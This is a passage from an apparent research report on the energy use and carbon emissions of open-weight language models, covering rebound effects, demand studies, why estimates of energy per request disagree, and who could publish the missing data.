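Husom, Nylund and Prillard (2026) reach a similar recommendation in *Wasted large language models* by treating models as products that can become waste. They apply the European Union's waste hierarchy, which ranks prevention first, followed by reuse, recycling, recovery and disposal. They count a model as waste when people discard it and stop using it, and they count fine-tuning or merging an old model as a form of recycling. They argue that these methods save energy mainly by reducing the need to train new models.

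They explicitly leave out whether having more models to choose from raises total use, so their argument applies to T but not to U. Their definition of waste also fits the decision to train better than the decision to publish. If Meta had published Llama 3 and nobody had used it, the release would have added almost no emissions beyond those from storing and copying the files. If a thousand people had used it, the model would not have counted as waste, but emissions would have fallen only if some of them had canceled a training run or switched from a less efficient model.

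A release can also cause additional training, which would make T negative. Taboga describes how OpenAI published open models after DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, in January 2025. Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax also released open models that year. Some of these models would have been trained anyway, and it isn't clear how many were a response to DeepSeek.

Competition also shortens the time each model stays useful. Husom and colleagues cite a study by Ana Trisovic, who tracked 62 language models through 108,000 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. She found that researchers were losing interest in models sooner, mainly because rivals appeared faster. If open releases speed up that competition, they may lead to more training than they prevent.

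### The case for growth

The argument that open models raise emissions relies on the rebound effect, the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper or more efficient. Suppose a bank uses 100 MWh a year to run a model and then halves the energy per request. If it sends the same number of requests, it saves 50 MWh. If the lower cost leads it to send 40 percent more, it uses 70 MWh and saves only 30, so the rebound cancels 40 percent of the expected saving. If it more than doubles its requests, total energy use rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

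Raza and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. In a direct rebound, people use the same service more, as the bank does. In an indirect rebound, the lower cost makes new uses worthwhile, such as summarising every old customer letter. An economy-wide rebound comes from broader changes in production and spending. With open models, they worry that each developer sees only the small footprint of one more fine-tune or deployment, while nobody sees the total. They propose shared reporting instead of limits on releases, and they don't treat openness as the root problem.

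Luccioni, who made the case for reuse, has also warned about rebound. Raza and colleagues summarise her 2025 paper with Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford as arguing that efficiency cannot guarantee lower emissions without governance and limits on demand. The two positions are compatible because a published model can save a laboratory from repeating a training run and also lead thousands of people to send requests they would not otherwise have sent.

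Raza and colleagues concede that nobody has firmly established a causal effect. They support their argument with the fall in energy per request, the 18 billion messages a week sent to ChatGPT by July 2025, and the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres' electricity use will grow from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. But ChatGPT is a closed service and the projection covers all data centre computing, so neither figure measures how much would change if developers stopped publishing weights.

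Evidence on training has the same weakness. Morand and colleagues estimated the energy used to train 234 notable models and found that it grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025, even as processors became far more efficient. Models trained on more efficient processors tended to use more total energy. They call this consistent with a producer rebound, in which developers spend efficiency gains on larger models. The pattern could also arise if developers had bigger budgets and wanted larger models regardless of efficiency. The analysis does not compare open models with closed ones, so it cannot show how much energy use results from publishing a model.

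### A break-even for Llama 3

Suppose that one laboratory dropped a training run the size of Llama 3's because Meta published the weights. The 7.7 million GPU-hours saved would offset

7,700,000 ÷ 500 = 15,400

fine-tunes of 500 GPU-hours each, so ordinary fine-tuning would struggle to cancel the saving. Even the hypothetical mix of 50,000 derivatives described earlier takes only about 8 percent as much computing as the avoided run.

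Added use could cancel the saving much more easily, because 18 billion requests at 0.3 Wh each would use 5.4 GWh, as much as the avoided run. The table shows how the two terms interact, assuming that half of the fine-tuning in the mix, about 0.2 GWh, would not have happened without the release and that moved requests use as much energy as before.

| Avoided runs the size of Llama 3's | 1.8 billion added requests | 9 billion added requests | 90 billion added requests |
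|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.7 GWh | +2.9 GWh | +27.2 GWh |
| 0.1 | +0.2 GWh | +2.4 GWh | +26.7 GWh |
| 1 | −4.7 GWh | −2.5 GWh | +21.8 GWh |

The row for 0.1 runs describes a one-in-ten chance that the release led a laboratory to drop a run of this size. The release saves energy only in the bottom row, and only if fewer than about 17 billion requests are new.

Added use therefore has the largest influence on the result, since it can plausibly vary by billions of requests, while few laboratories could have trained such a model. Moved use also matters. If people moved 9 billion requests to Llama 3 from a model that used 0.1 Wh more per request, the release would save another 0.9 GWh, enough to reverse the sign in the upper two rows of the first column.

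### What happened when new models appeared

The most direct evidence on added use comes from counting tokens before and after a release. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, did this for three closed models using daily data from OpenRouter. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended this to six closed models on OpenRouter and two more releases on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

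The releases had very different effects. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, almost all of the new model's use moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose use fell by nearly as much as the new model's rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Two other releases seem to have added use, because their use rose quickly without a matching drop in other popular models. These were Gemini 2.0 Flash, released earlier that month, and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap model for programmers that was free in one popular coding app.

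But these comparisons assume that a release doesn't draw people to OpenRouter from elsewhere, as Fradkin notes. If a developer switches from buying Gemini directly from Google to buying it through OpenRouter, the data show new tokens even though the developer sends no more requests than before. The error could be large, because OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market for running language models (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*).

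The comparisons also assume that nothing else changed demand at the same time, but OpenRouter was growing fast throughout. Demirer and colleagues plotted its total tokens against the dates of major releases and saw an unusual jump only after Grok Code Fast 1, so the effect of a typical release was too small to see against the trend.

Their one open-model case is DeepSeek R1 on Azure, where they tracked the share of firms using other leading models around the launch. This measure can show that firms are switching, but not whether total computing rose, because it counts each firm once regardless of how many requests it sends.

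*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports the volume of requests to widely used open models and finds that Qwen2.5-72B remained popular despite later Qwen releases. This suggests that a new open model does not immediately replace its predecessor. The data are a single snapshot, so they cannot show whether the newer models created new use or drew it from elsewhere.

All these studies examine model releases. Withdrawing a model would also be a useful test, since requests that disappeared with it would probably have been added use, unlike requests that moved to another model. Developers cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, but a host can stop offering a model, which would at least show what its own customers do next.

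### Switching between open and closed models

If people treat open and closed models as close substitutes, most requests to an open model would otherwise have gone to a closed one. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University, Lisk (2026) tests for substitution using 27 weeks of data on 53 models. Prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 products by company and price tier, then estimated how each product's price affects demand for the others.

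Economists measure such responses with an elasticity, the percentage change in use that follows a 1 percent change in price. When the price of one product rose by 10 percent, use of another product of the same type, open or closed, rose by about 1.3 percent on average, while use of a product of the other type rose by less than 0.1 percent. The first increase was about 15 times the second, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 49.

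The contrast is strong, but the size of the cross-group response depends partly on the method. In Lisk's type of model, the response equals the price coefficient, 0.211, times the market share of the product whose price changed. Each product's share is small partly because Lisk assumed the whole market was twice the size of OpenRouter's traffic. That assumption also sets how much demand lies outside the platform, so the results cannot show how much use a new AI model would attract from people who were not already using one.

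Other evidence also suggests that switching from closed to open models is limited. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones with the same test scores, yet handled a minority of OpenRouter's tokens throughout 2025. MIT Sloan reports an estimate that the industry could save about $25 billion a year by using open models wherever they are the better choice. Nagle attributes companies' reluctance partly to the real costs of switching and partly to misconceptions.

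A single release may add few requests even if open models as a whole add many. Without Llama 3, many of its users would probably have chosen another open model, so publishing it mostly moved their requests from other models and added few. Without any open models, those users would have had to use a closed service or none. If they are as reluctant to use closed services as Lisk's results suggest, they would never have sent many of their requests.

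As in the earlier market with four suppliers, the effects of individual decisions do not add up to the total effect. Here their sum would be too small, because removing one of several similar open models changes little, while removing all of them could change a great deal.

### How demand responds to price

Price studies are relevant to estimating added use because publishing a model usually makes it cheaper to use. Many hosts can offer the same weights, so they compete on price, while the developer of a closed model controls who sells it.

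Demirer and colleagues compared hosts that offered the same open model at different prices, which holds model quality constant. They estimated an elasticity of −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10 percent sells about 12 percent more tokens. Many of those tokens come from rival hosts of the same model, so the response of the whole market must be smaller. The researchers conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, but leave open whether one occurs over several years as firms find new uses for cheaper models.

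Lisk's estimate of −0.78 for a whole product is also below the threshold of 1 in absolute value. But the estimate became −1.10 when he assumed a total market of 1.5 times OpenRouter's traffic instead of 2 times. Whether his result crosses the threshold therefore depends on the size of the total market, which nobody has measured.

The threshold matters less for an open release than these debates imply. It determines whether total energy rises when a model needs less energy per token and its price falls in proportion. If price and energy per token both halve, then with an elasticity of −0.78, use rises by 72 percent and total energy falls by 14 percent. With an elasticity of −1.11, use rises by 116 percent and total energy rises by 8 percent.

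Publishing weights can lower the price without changing the energy per token, because competition reduces hosts' profit margins. Energy use then rises with any increase in tokens, even if the elasticity is well below 1 in absolute value. With an elasticity of −0.78, a 10 percent price cut from lower margins alone would raise both tokens and energy by about 9 percent.

An open release could also affect use of closed models by pushing their prices down. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, uses a theoretical model to predict that a closed company's best response to open competition is to cut prices for its mid-range customers. In the OpenRouter data, closed models mostly kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, although their developers may respond by pricing later models differently.

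Comparing prices across models is less informative. Aubakirova and Midha plotted cost against use for the models on OpenRouter and found an almost flat line. Expensive models are often better at difficult tasks, so customers may pay more for them. The flat line does not show how much more customers would use the same model if it became cheaper.

### Why rising totals do not prove rebound

Taboga estimates that OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, to 58 trillion in July 2026. Over the same period, tokens for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion. Quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI processors, nearly doubled between early 2025 and early 2026. Taboga calls this growth the Jevons paradox in practice.

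These figures rule out the possibility that open models simply took a fixed amount of work from closed ones, but they don't show how much traffic would have grown without R1. Taboga points to reasoning models and agents, which need more tokens for each task and which closed developers were also building. The timing is not much help either, because growth was fastest more than a year after R1's release. Traffic grew 14-fold in the first year and then almost 8-fold in the next six months.

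A shortage of processors can also limit how much use a release adds. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity within days, and the company paused new subscriptions. If processors everywhere are busy, requests to a new model mostly displace other work until manufacturers supply more chips. The added emissions come later, from the extra chips and power plants that the demand helps justify.

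### A study that could measure the effect

Demirer and colleagues describe the ideal experiment as randomly giving some users access to a model and withholding it from others. Nobody can fully withhold an open model, because anyone can download it, but a cloud company could still randomise convenient access. It could offer a new open model to a random half of its customers on release day and to the rest three months later, then compare the two groups' electricity use for all AI work, whichever models they run.

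Some customers in the waiting group would get the model elsewhere, and some in the first group would ignore it. The analyst can correct for this by dividing the difference in electricity by the difference in adoption:

effect per adopter = (electricity of the first group − electricity of the waiting group) ÷ (adoption in the first group − adoption in the waiting group)

Suppose the first group averages 103 kWh per customer each month and the waiting group 100. If 40 percent of the first group adopt the model and 10 percent of the waiting group do, the effect per adopter is

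3 kWh ÷ 0.30 = 10 kWh.

If adopters use 35 kWh a month on the new model, 25 kWh of that replaces electricity they would have used on other models. Counting all 35 kWh as additional would overstate the change by a factor of 3.5. The calculation assumes that the early offer affects electricity use only by leading people to adopt the model.

The company would also need to know what customers run outside its cloud, and it could ask a sample of them to report this. A few customers use far more tokens than the rest, so it should match customers by past use before assigning them to groups. Otherwise, one large customer could determine the result.

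The trial would measure added and moved use together, including any fine-tuning customers did on the platform. It would miss people who start using AI only because the weights are free, and the effect of price cuts that reach both groups. Comparing countries could help estimate these effects. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. Researchers could compare total AI use in those governments with use in governments without a ban. The bans cover only government staff and arose from security concerns, so the results might not apply to private firms.

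Estimating how much training an open release avoids needs a separate study. The best records may be applications for time on public supercomputers, in which researchers usually have to describe their plans. An analyst could count the GPU-hours requested for pretraining before and after a major open release, and compare projects that the new model could replace with projects that it could not. For Llama 3, these might be general English-language models and speech models. If requests for the first kind fell relative to the second, the difference would estimate the training avoided. If they rose instead, the release may have encouraged more training than it prevented. This method would miss private laboratories, which do the largest runs, unless they disclosed the plans they cancelled.

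## Why published estimates of AI energy and carbon disagree

Any estimate of what a release adds or saves needs a figure for energy per request, and published figures for seemingly identical requests can differ tenfold. Sometimes one of the figures is wrong. For example, Raza and colleagues report far more computing for fine-tuning than *Hugging Carbon* implies, but their inputs cannot produce that result. More often, the figures describe different services or count different equipment. Estimates of BLOOM's training footprint vary fivefold for that reason.

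### How to compare two figures

Six checks explain most disagreements:

1. Service: whether both figures cover the same model, the same period and answers of similar length.
2. Boundary: which of the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, cooling, hardware manufacture and training each figure includes.
3. Statistic: whether each figure is a median, a mean or a single example that someone chose as typical.
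4. Hardware and load: which chips ran the model, and how many requests they handled at once.
5. Electricity factor: for emissions, which carbon intensity the analyst applied, and whether it is location-based or market-based.
6. Evidence: whether someone metered the energy or calculated it from assumptions.

At each step, the analyst adjusts one figure to match the other and sees how much of the gap remains. The differences multiply, so three twofold differences produce an eightfold gap.

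*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both 0.10 Wh and 0.24 Wh for a median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025. The lower figure counts only the AI chips, in the data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Averaging over all the data centres raises it to 0.14 Wh. The rest of the server adds 0.06 Wh, idle machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion 0.02 Wh. The choice of data centres therefore accounts for a factor of 1.4 and the wider accounting boundary for a factor of 1.7, which multiply to the full 2.4-fold gap.

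Open models allow a stricter comparison because different testers can run identical weights. Elsworth and colleagues plot two benchmark results for Llama 3.1 70B, about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt. The 1.7 Wh figure matches that of AI Energy Score, which sends the processor one request at a time. Both figures are measurements of the same model, so the sixfold gap comes from the test conditions and the measurement boundary.

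Measurements can also be wrong. AI Energy Score and the BLOOM study both used CodeCarbon, a program that estimates a computer's energy use while it runs. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) compared such tools with external meters and found errors of up to 40 percent. An error of that size matters when comparing two similar models, but it cannot explain a tenfold gap.

### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

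In 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, Alex de Vries published a calculated figure of about 3 Wh per request. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* calculates 0.3 Wh per request for a later model, GPT-4o.

Epoch AI assumes an answer of 500 tokens from a model with 100 billion active weights. At two operations per weight per token, the answer takes 10¹⁴ operations. An H100 can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, but Epoch AI assumes that it achieves only a tenth of that, so the answer takes about one second of processor time. At 1,050 watts, including the server and cooling, the answer uses about 0.3 Wh.

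De Vries started from another firm's estimate of how many servers ChatGPT needed, which assumed 2,000-token answers. At 800 watts per processor, 3 Wh is 13.5 seconds of processor time, so the older A100 chips would have been running at about 17 percent of their peak speed if they only wrote answers. With that figure, the tenfold gap splits into five parts:

| Assumption | De Vries | Epoch AI | Effect on the estimate |
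|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the answer | 2,000 | 500 | 4 times lower |
| Active weights | 175 billion | 100 billion | 1.75 times lower |
| Peak operations per second | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 times lower |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 17% (implied) | 10% | 1.7 times higher |
| Power per processor | 800 W | 1,050 W | 1.3 times higher |

The largest factor is a change in the assumed answer length, which corrects a guess about how people used ChatGPT in 2023. The tenfold drop in the estimates therefore overstates how much more efficient chatbots became.

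Epoch AI also had to guess GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has not published, and its speed. It based its assumption that the processors run at 10 percent of peak speed partly on the price of an open model, Llama 3.1 405B. At full speed, an H100 that rents for $2 an hour could produce a million Llama tokens for 22 cents, but hosts charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, their processors ran at about 6 percent of peak, which would raise the estimate for GPT-4o to almost 0.5 Wh. Using the average length of real chat answers, about 270 tokens, would instead lower the original estimate to 0.16 Wh. Epoch AI gives a range of 0.1 to 4 Wh under other assumptions, and 40 Wh for a request that includes 100,000 tokens of text.

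*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), from the same organisation, gives a higher figure of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. Unlike the 0.3 Wh figure, it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the increase does not mean that chatbots became less efficient.

### Google's median and OpenAI's average

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Two months later, Google published its figure of 0.24 Wh. The table shows the results of the checks for both figures and for Epoch AI's.

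| | Google, 0.24 Wh | OpenAI, 0.34 Wh | Epoch AI, 0.3 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Text prompts to Gemini apps | ChatGPT queries | A 500-token answer from GPT-4o |
| Boundary | Chips, servers, idle machines, cooling | Not stated | Chips, servers, cooling |
| Statistic | Median | Average | One assumed example |
| Load | Actual traffic | Not stated | 10% of peak speed |
| Evidence | Metered | Not stated | Calculated |

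The table doesn't show that Gemini is more efficient than ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton notes that Altman's statement leaves out a lot, including its method. Google's paper is far more complete, but it never precisely defines a prompt, as Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*.

Google's median is also unusual. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and finds the one that serves the middle prompt. That model's average becomes the median. Suppose a service has three models:

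| Model | Share of prompts | Energy per prompt (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 0.10 |
| Medium | 35% | 0.24 |
| Large | 25% | 1.50 |

The middle prompt goes to the medium model, so the median is 0.24 Wh. The mean, which determines the electricity bill, is 0.50 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would therefore miss about half the energy. If the service moved 15 percent of all prompts from the medium model to the small one, the median would drop to 0.10 Wh, but total energy would fall by only 4 percent.

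Google chose the median because a few prompts with very long outputs, or to little-used models, distort the mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user, but not for estimating total energy use. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* estimates that total energy more than doubles if a tenth of requests need long reasoning. In its summary of the study, the consultancy IntuitionLabs quotes 0.31 Wh for the median request and 3.91 Wh for a long reasoning answer. If one answer in ten is long, these figures give a mean of 0.67 Wh.

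Estimates also depend on their date. Google reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, and attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. This implies a median of about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. By Google's measure, the 3 Wh estimate that critics later dismissed as far too high would have been too low for Gemini at that time.

Google estimates emissions of 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt, of which 0.023 grams come from electricity, based on a market-based factor of 94 grams per kWh. Using Google's location-based factor of 345 grams per kWh instead raises the total estimate to about 0.09 grams.

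### Inferring closed models from open ones

Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how its models compare in energy use. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released CLEER, a method for estimating these differences from outside the companies.

The company first ran more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, on hardware whose power use it could measure. It varied the batch size, the type of processor and the way it split a model across processors, and collected measurements over 425 million tokens. It then matched each closed model to the open models whose observed performance was closest. CLEER uses the measured power curves of these open models to project the closed model's energy per token. Finally, the company calibrated the results against the few figures that providers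 have disclosed.

Outsiders cannot meter Google's own chips, so estimating Gemini's energy use requires a different method. CLEER starts from the energy figures Google published for its chips and adjusts them for each model's observed performance. Agreement between CLEER's estimate and Google's figure of 0.24 Wh would therefore not independently confirm either.

CLEER's estimates for the same task differ more than 30-fold between models. The providers' most capable models use nearly four times as much energy on average as their lightweight ones. Newer models are not consistently more efficient than older ones. Google's 33-fold fall fits with this because it is for a service that can move its users to smaller models.

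The proxy step assumes that models with similar observable performance use similar amounts of energy, but neither response speed nor quality is a reliable guide to energy use. A host can send each user 60 tokens a second from a small model that serves hundreds of people at once or from a large model that serves a few. The large model may need many times more energy for each token, since batching alone changes energy per token three- to fivefold. Two models with similar test scores can also have very different numbers of active weights.

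*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites an earlier estimate, inferred from public performance data, that a medium-length Gemini prompt uses 1.6 to 2.2 Wh. Google's metered median is 0.24 Wh. The estimate was far too high, or at least measured something else, though longer prompts or a larger Gemini model may explain some of the gap. CLEER should be more accurate because it can be calibrated against measurements from open models and some disclosures, but it inherits the weaknesses of those disclosures, such as the lack of a stated boundary for OpenAI's figure.

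CLEER's estimates could be too high or too low. Elsworth and colleagues suggest that open models in benchmarks are probably less efficient for their quality than the best closed ones, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates would be too low if a closed model has more active weights than its proxies. Anthropic also serves Claude partly on chips from Amazon and Google, and Nvidia power curves may not describe those chips accurately.

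A blind test could measure the error in outside estimates. A commercial host could meter its machines while serving an open model, and analysts could estimate the model's energy use without using any knowledge of its weights. Boris Gamazaychikov, who runs the Sustainable AI Group, told Heatmap that he hopes providers who think the estimates are wrong will "prove it with some actual data".

Carbon estimates also depend on assumptions about electricity supply and data-centre overheads. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes by default that on-site gas generators supply the electricity, at 640 grams per kWh, and that PUE is 1.45. Google's prompt used about 0.22 Wh before cooling and other overheads. With CLEER's defaults, the same server energy produces 0.20 grams, nine times Google's estimate of 0.023 grams.

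The gas assumption fits only some sites. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that about 30 percent of planned US data-centre capacity is to have its own generation, nearly three-quarters of it gas, which is a little over a fifth of all planned capacity. The dashboard lets users change both values, so anyone who quotes its carbon figures should say which values they used.

### Coding agents

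A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code calls the model many times for one instruction. Each call resends the files and messages so far, so the model reads far more text than it writes. Hosts cache intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the whole history, but have not published how much energy reading from the cache takes.

In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) derived energy per token from Epoch AI's work and applied it to the token counts that Claude Code logged on his computer. Willison (2026) summarises the result as 4,400 typical queries a day, or 1.3 kWh at 0.3 Wh each. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did the same with his own logs in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. He estimates 0.6 kWh for his median session and 3.0 kWh for an average day, more than two refrigerators use.

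The two men probably worked differently, and they used different energy factors, so the gap between 1.3 and 3.0 kWh is weak evidence about Claude Code. Hausfather's estimate for a day ranges from 1.2 to 5.9 kWh. Nearly all of that range comes from his assumption that reading a cached token takes between 1 and 25 percent of the energy of processing a new one. If a session has 100 calls that each reread 50,000 tokens, the model reads 5 million tokens from the cache. Under his assumption, that takes as much energy as processing between 50,000 and 1.25 million new tokens.

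Ratios between agents and chat also vary with the unit. CLEER's typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session on the same model, and a heavy one more than 100 times as much. According to Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?*, Hausfather's median prompt used 600 times as much as a chat query. (The article gives this as 150 kilowatt-hours, but 600 × 0.24 Wh is about 150 watt-hours.)

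Both ratios could be right. A chat session contains several queries, and a query to a free chatbot usually goes to a lightweight model. If a session has five queries and the chatbot's model uses a quarter of the energy of the agent's, CLEER's ratio of 27 becomes

27 × 5 × 4 = 540.

*Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026) compares open models on long tasks in fields such as law, finance and coding. It estimates each model's energy use with EcoLogits, a program that bases its estimates on the model's size and the number of tokens it produced, in this case on the 2,157 tasks of the Vals Index. The estimates for the whole set range from 24 kWh for Ling 3.0 Flash to 1,800 kWh for Qwen3.8 Max, or roughly 11 to 830 Wh per task.

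These estimates exclude the energy for reading input and for the cache, which can be a large part of an agent's total. But EcoLogits may overstate the energy for generating output. Elsworth and colleagues cite an EcoLogits estimate of 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for a 50-token answer, several times Epoch AI's figure for an answer ten times as long. The ranking of models is more reliable than the absolute values, provided the models read similar amounts of text.

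CLEER and Vals AI also rank models differently. CLEER uses the same number of tokens for every model, so it compares energy per token and doesn't penalize long answers. Vals AI counts the tokens each model actually used. In an informal test by Epoch AI, two OpenAI reasoning models wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o for the same questions, so a model could do well on one ranking and badly on the other.

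Price is a poor guide to energy use or emissions. In about one in five of CLEER's comparisons, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* considers a hypothetical company that spends $100,000 a year on a model. An emission factor per dollar gives 13.4 tonnes, token counts give 3.7 to 5.4, and figures from the provider give 3.2 to 4.5. The dollar method overstates emissions here because the model's price is high relative to the electricity it uses. It would understate emissions for a heavily discounted model.

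### What life-cycle disclosures add

The French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2 in July 2025, which it produced with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency, ADEME. Elsworth and colleagues quote its result for a 400-token reply as 1.14 grams of CO2e and 45 millilitres of water. Sandbu's *How big is a fish?* adds the third indicator, 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent for the metals and minerals used, and notes that the figures exclude the user's device.

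Mistral's emissions per reply are 38 times Google's 0.03 grams. Using Google's location-based emission factor reduces the ratio to about 12. Model size does not obviously explain the remaining difference. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion weights, all active, so a 400-token reply takes about as many operations as Epoch AI's example. By Epoch AI's method, the reply would use 0.3 Wh and emit about 0.1 grams on the average US grid.

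Several things could explain the remaining factor of ten, including lightly loaded servers, a larger share of hardware manufacture or a dirtier electricity supply. The three indicators do not include kilowatt-hours, so outsiders cannot tell which matters most. Publishing the electricity used per reply would let them separate the efficiency of the service from the effects of the grid and the hardware.

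A life-cycle assessment's main advantage is that it covers effects that energy figures miss. Google's paper includes the manufacture of chips and servers in its emissions, but it doesn't measure metal use and counts only the water its data centres consume, 0.26 millilitres per prompt. Water use at power stations would add roughly 0.3 to 0.7 millilitres at the rates for the OLMo clusters in Texas and Iowa. The total would still be far below Mistral's 45 millilitres, which suggests that Mistral's assessment includes much more water from elsewhere in the supply chain or a much higher energy use.

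Mistral's figure per reply is marginal and leaves out training. The company separately reports 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent for the model after 18 months of use, but its wording doesn't make clear how much of this comes from training and how much from use. The 20,400 tonnes equal the marginal emissions of about 18 billion replies, so including or omitting them can easily change which of two services appears cleaner.

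Mistral Large 2 is an open model, although its licence restricts commercial use. The assessment covers Mistral's own activities. It cannot include use by people who run the model on their own machines, and its figure per reply does not apply to their hardware.

### Guessing how much computing closed models took

Outsiders usually don't know even how many GPU-hours it took to train a closed model. Epoch AI assumed that training GPT-4o drew 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, which is 43 to 54 GWh. It did not know how many processors OpenAI used, so it used the numbers for models it considered comparable, including the open Llama 3.1.

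Other analysts estimate how much computing a model used from how capable it is. This gives too high a figure when developers have since found ways to reach the same performance with less computing. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites research that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an estimate based on the relationship between capability and computing 16 months earlier would be about four times too high.

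Even when the count of operations is correct, the energy remains uncertain because energy use depends on the hardware. Ostrovsky puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10²⁶ operations. On H100s running at 27 to 45 percent of peak speed, this would take 62 to 104 million GPU-hours. At 0.90 to 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour, the range between Jean Zay's metered rate and the Olmo 3 estimate, that is 56 to 140 GWh. Newer chips would use less. Developers could replace such ranges with a single figure by publishing the electricity they used.

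An estimate that is too high for the final training run may still be too low for the whole project. Ostrovsky also reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of spending on research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers of open models, MiniMax and Z.ai. If a run took 10²⁶ operations, that ratio implies more than 4 × 10²⁶ for all the research behind it. An outsider's guess of 3 × 10²⁶ would then be three times too high for the run but too low for the research as a whole.

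### Totals for the whole sector

Analysts can also start with the total electricity that all data centres use. The International Energy Agency's special report on energy and AI (2025) put it at 415 TWh worldwide in 2024. For the United States, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) estimates 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, and projects 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* quotes a newer projection of 9 to 17 percent by 2030, up from about 5 percent in 2025.

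These totals include video streaming, cloud storage and ordinary business software, so analysts must decide how much to assign to AI, and their estimates differ widely. Epoch AI quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate of 11 TWh for US AI data centres in 2024, about 0.3 percent of national electricity use. Ostrovsky puts AI at "a few percent" in mid-2026. AI's power demand has roughly doubled each year, which would have raised its share to only 1.2 percent by then, so the two sources probably count different things as AI.

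A bottom-up total multiplies energy per request by the number of requests. For ChatGPT, using OpenAI's own figures,

2.5 billion messages a day × 0.34 Wh × 365 = 0.31 TWh a year.

Gartner's forecast for 2026 implies that AI servers worldwide will use about 175 TWh. The University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) says that running models accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the sector's energy. If that share applies to AI servers, running models would take at least 140 TWh, about 450 times as much as the ChatGPT messages.

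The gap doesn't prove that 0.34 Wh is wrong, because AI servers also rank advertisements, recommend videos, generate images and serve other companies' software, and the average may exclude ChatGPT's heaviest features. Agents could account for some of the gap. If 10 million people each used as much as Hausfather's 3.0 kWh a day, they would add 11 TWh a year, 35 times the total for ChatGPT messages. Still, published figures per request can explain only a little of the sector's electricity use.

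Neither method isolates open models. The sector totals are based on servers and buildings, and a server's electricity use doesn't show whether it runs an open model such as Llama 3 or a closed one. These totals also exclude the laptops and office computers on which many people run open models. A bottom-up total would need a count of all the tokens each open model processes, which nobody collects.

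Multiplying the 140 TWh by open models' share of tokens on a router gives an unreliable estimate of their electricity use, because much of the work on AI servers does not involve language models. The estimate would be 41 TWh with Vercel's share and 97 TWh with OpenRouter's. A token from a small open model also takes much less energy than one from a large closed model, so even an accurate share of tokens would not equal their share of electricity.

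## Reporting the result and who is responsible for each part

Many disagreements over AI's footprint would shrink if the people who hold the meter readings published them. For an open model, six kinds of actor hold parts of the data:

| Actor | What they can measure | What they can usefully publish |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer, such as Meta | GPU-hours, electricity and water for every run, including experiments | Separate totals for the final run and the whole project |
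| Fine-tuner, such as the small firm | GPU-hours and electricity of their own runs | The training they added, and the parent model |
| Model hub, such as Hugging Face | Downloads and declared parents | Totals for each model family, with the share of models that reported |
| Host | Electricity, and tokens for each model | Energy per thousand tokens, total tokens and region |
| Company using the model | Its servers' electricity, or the tokens it buys | Emissions in its yearly inventory |
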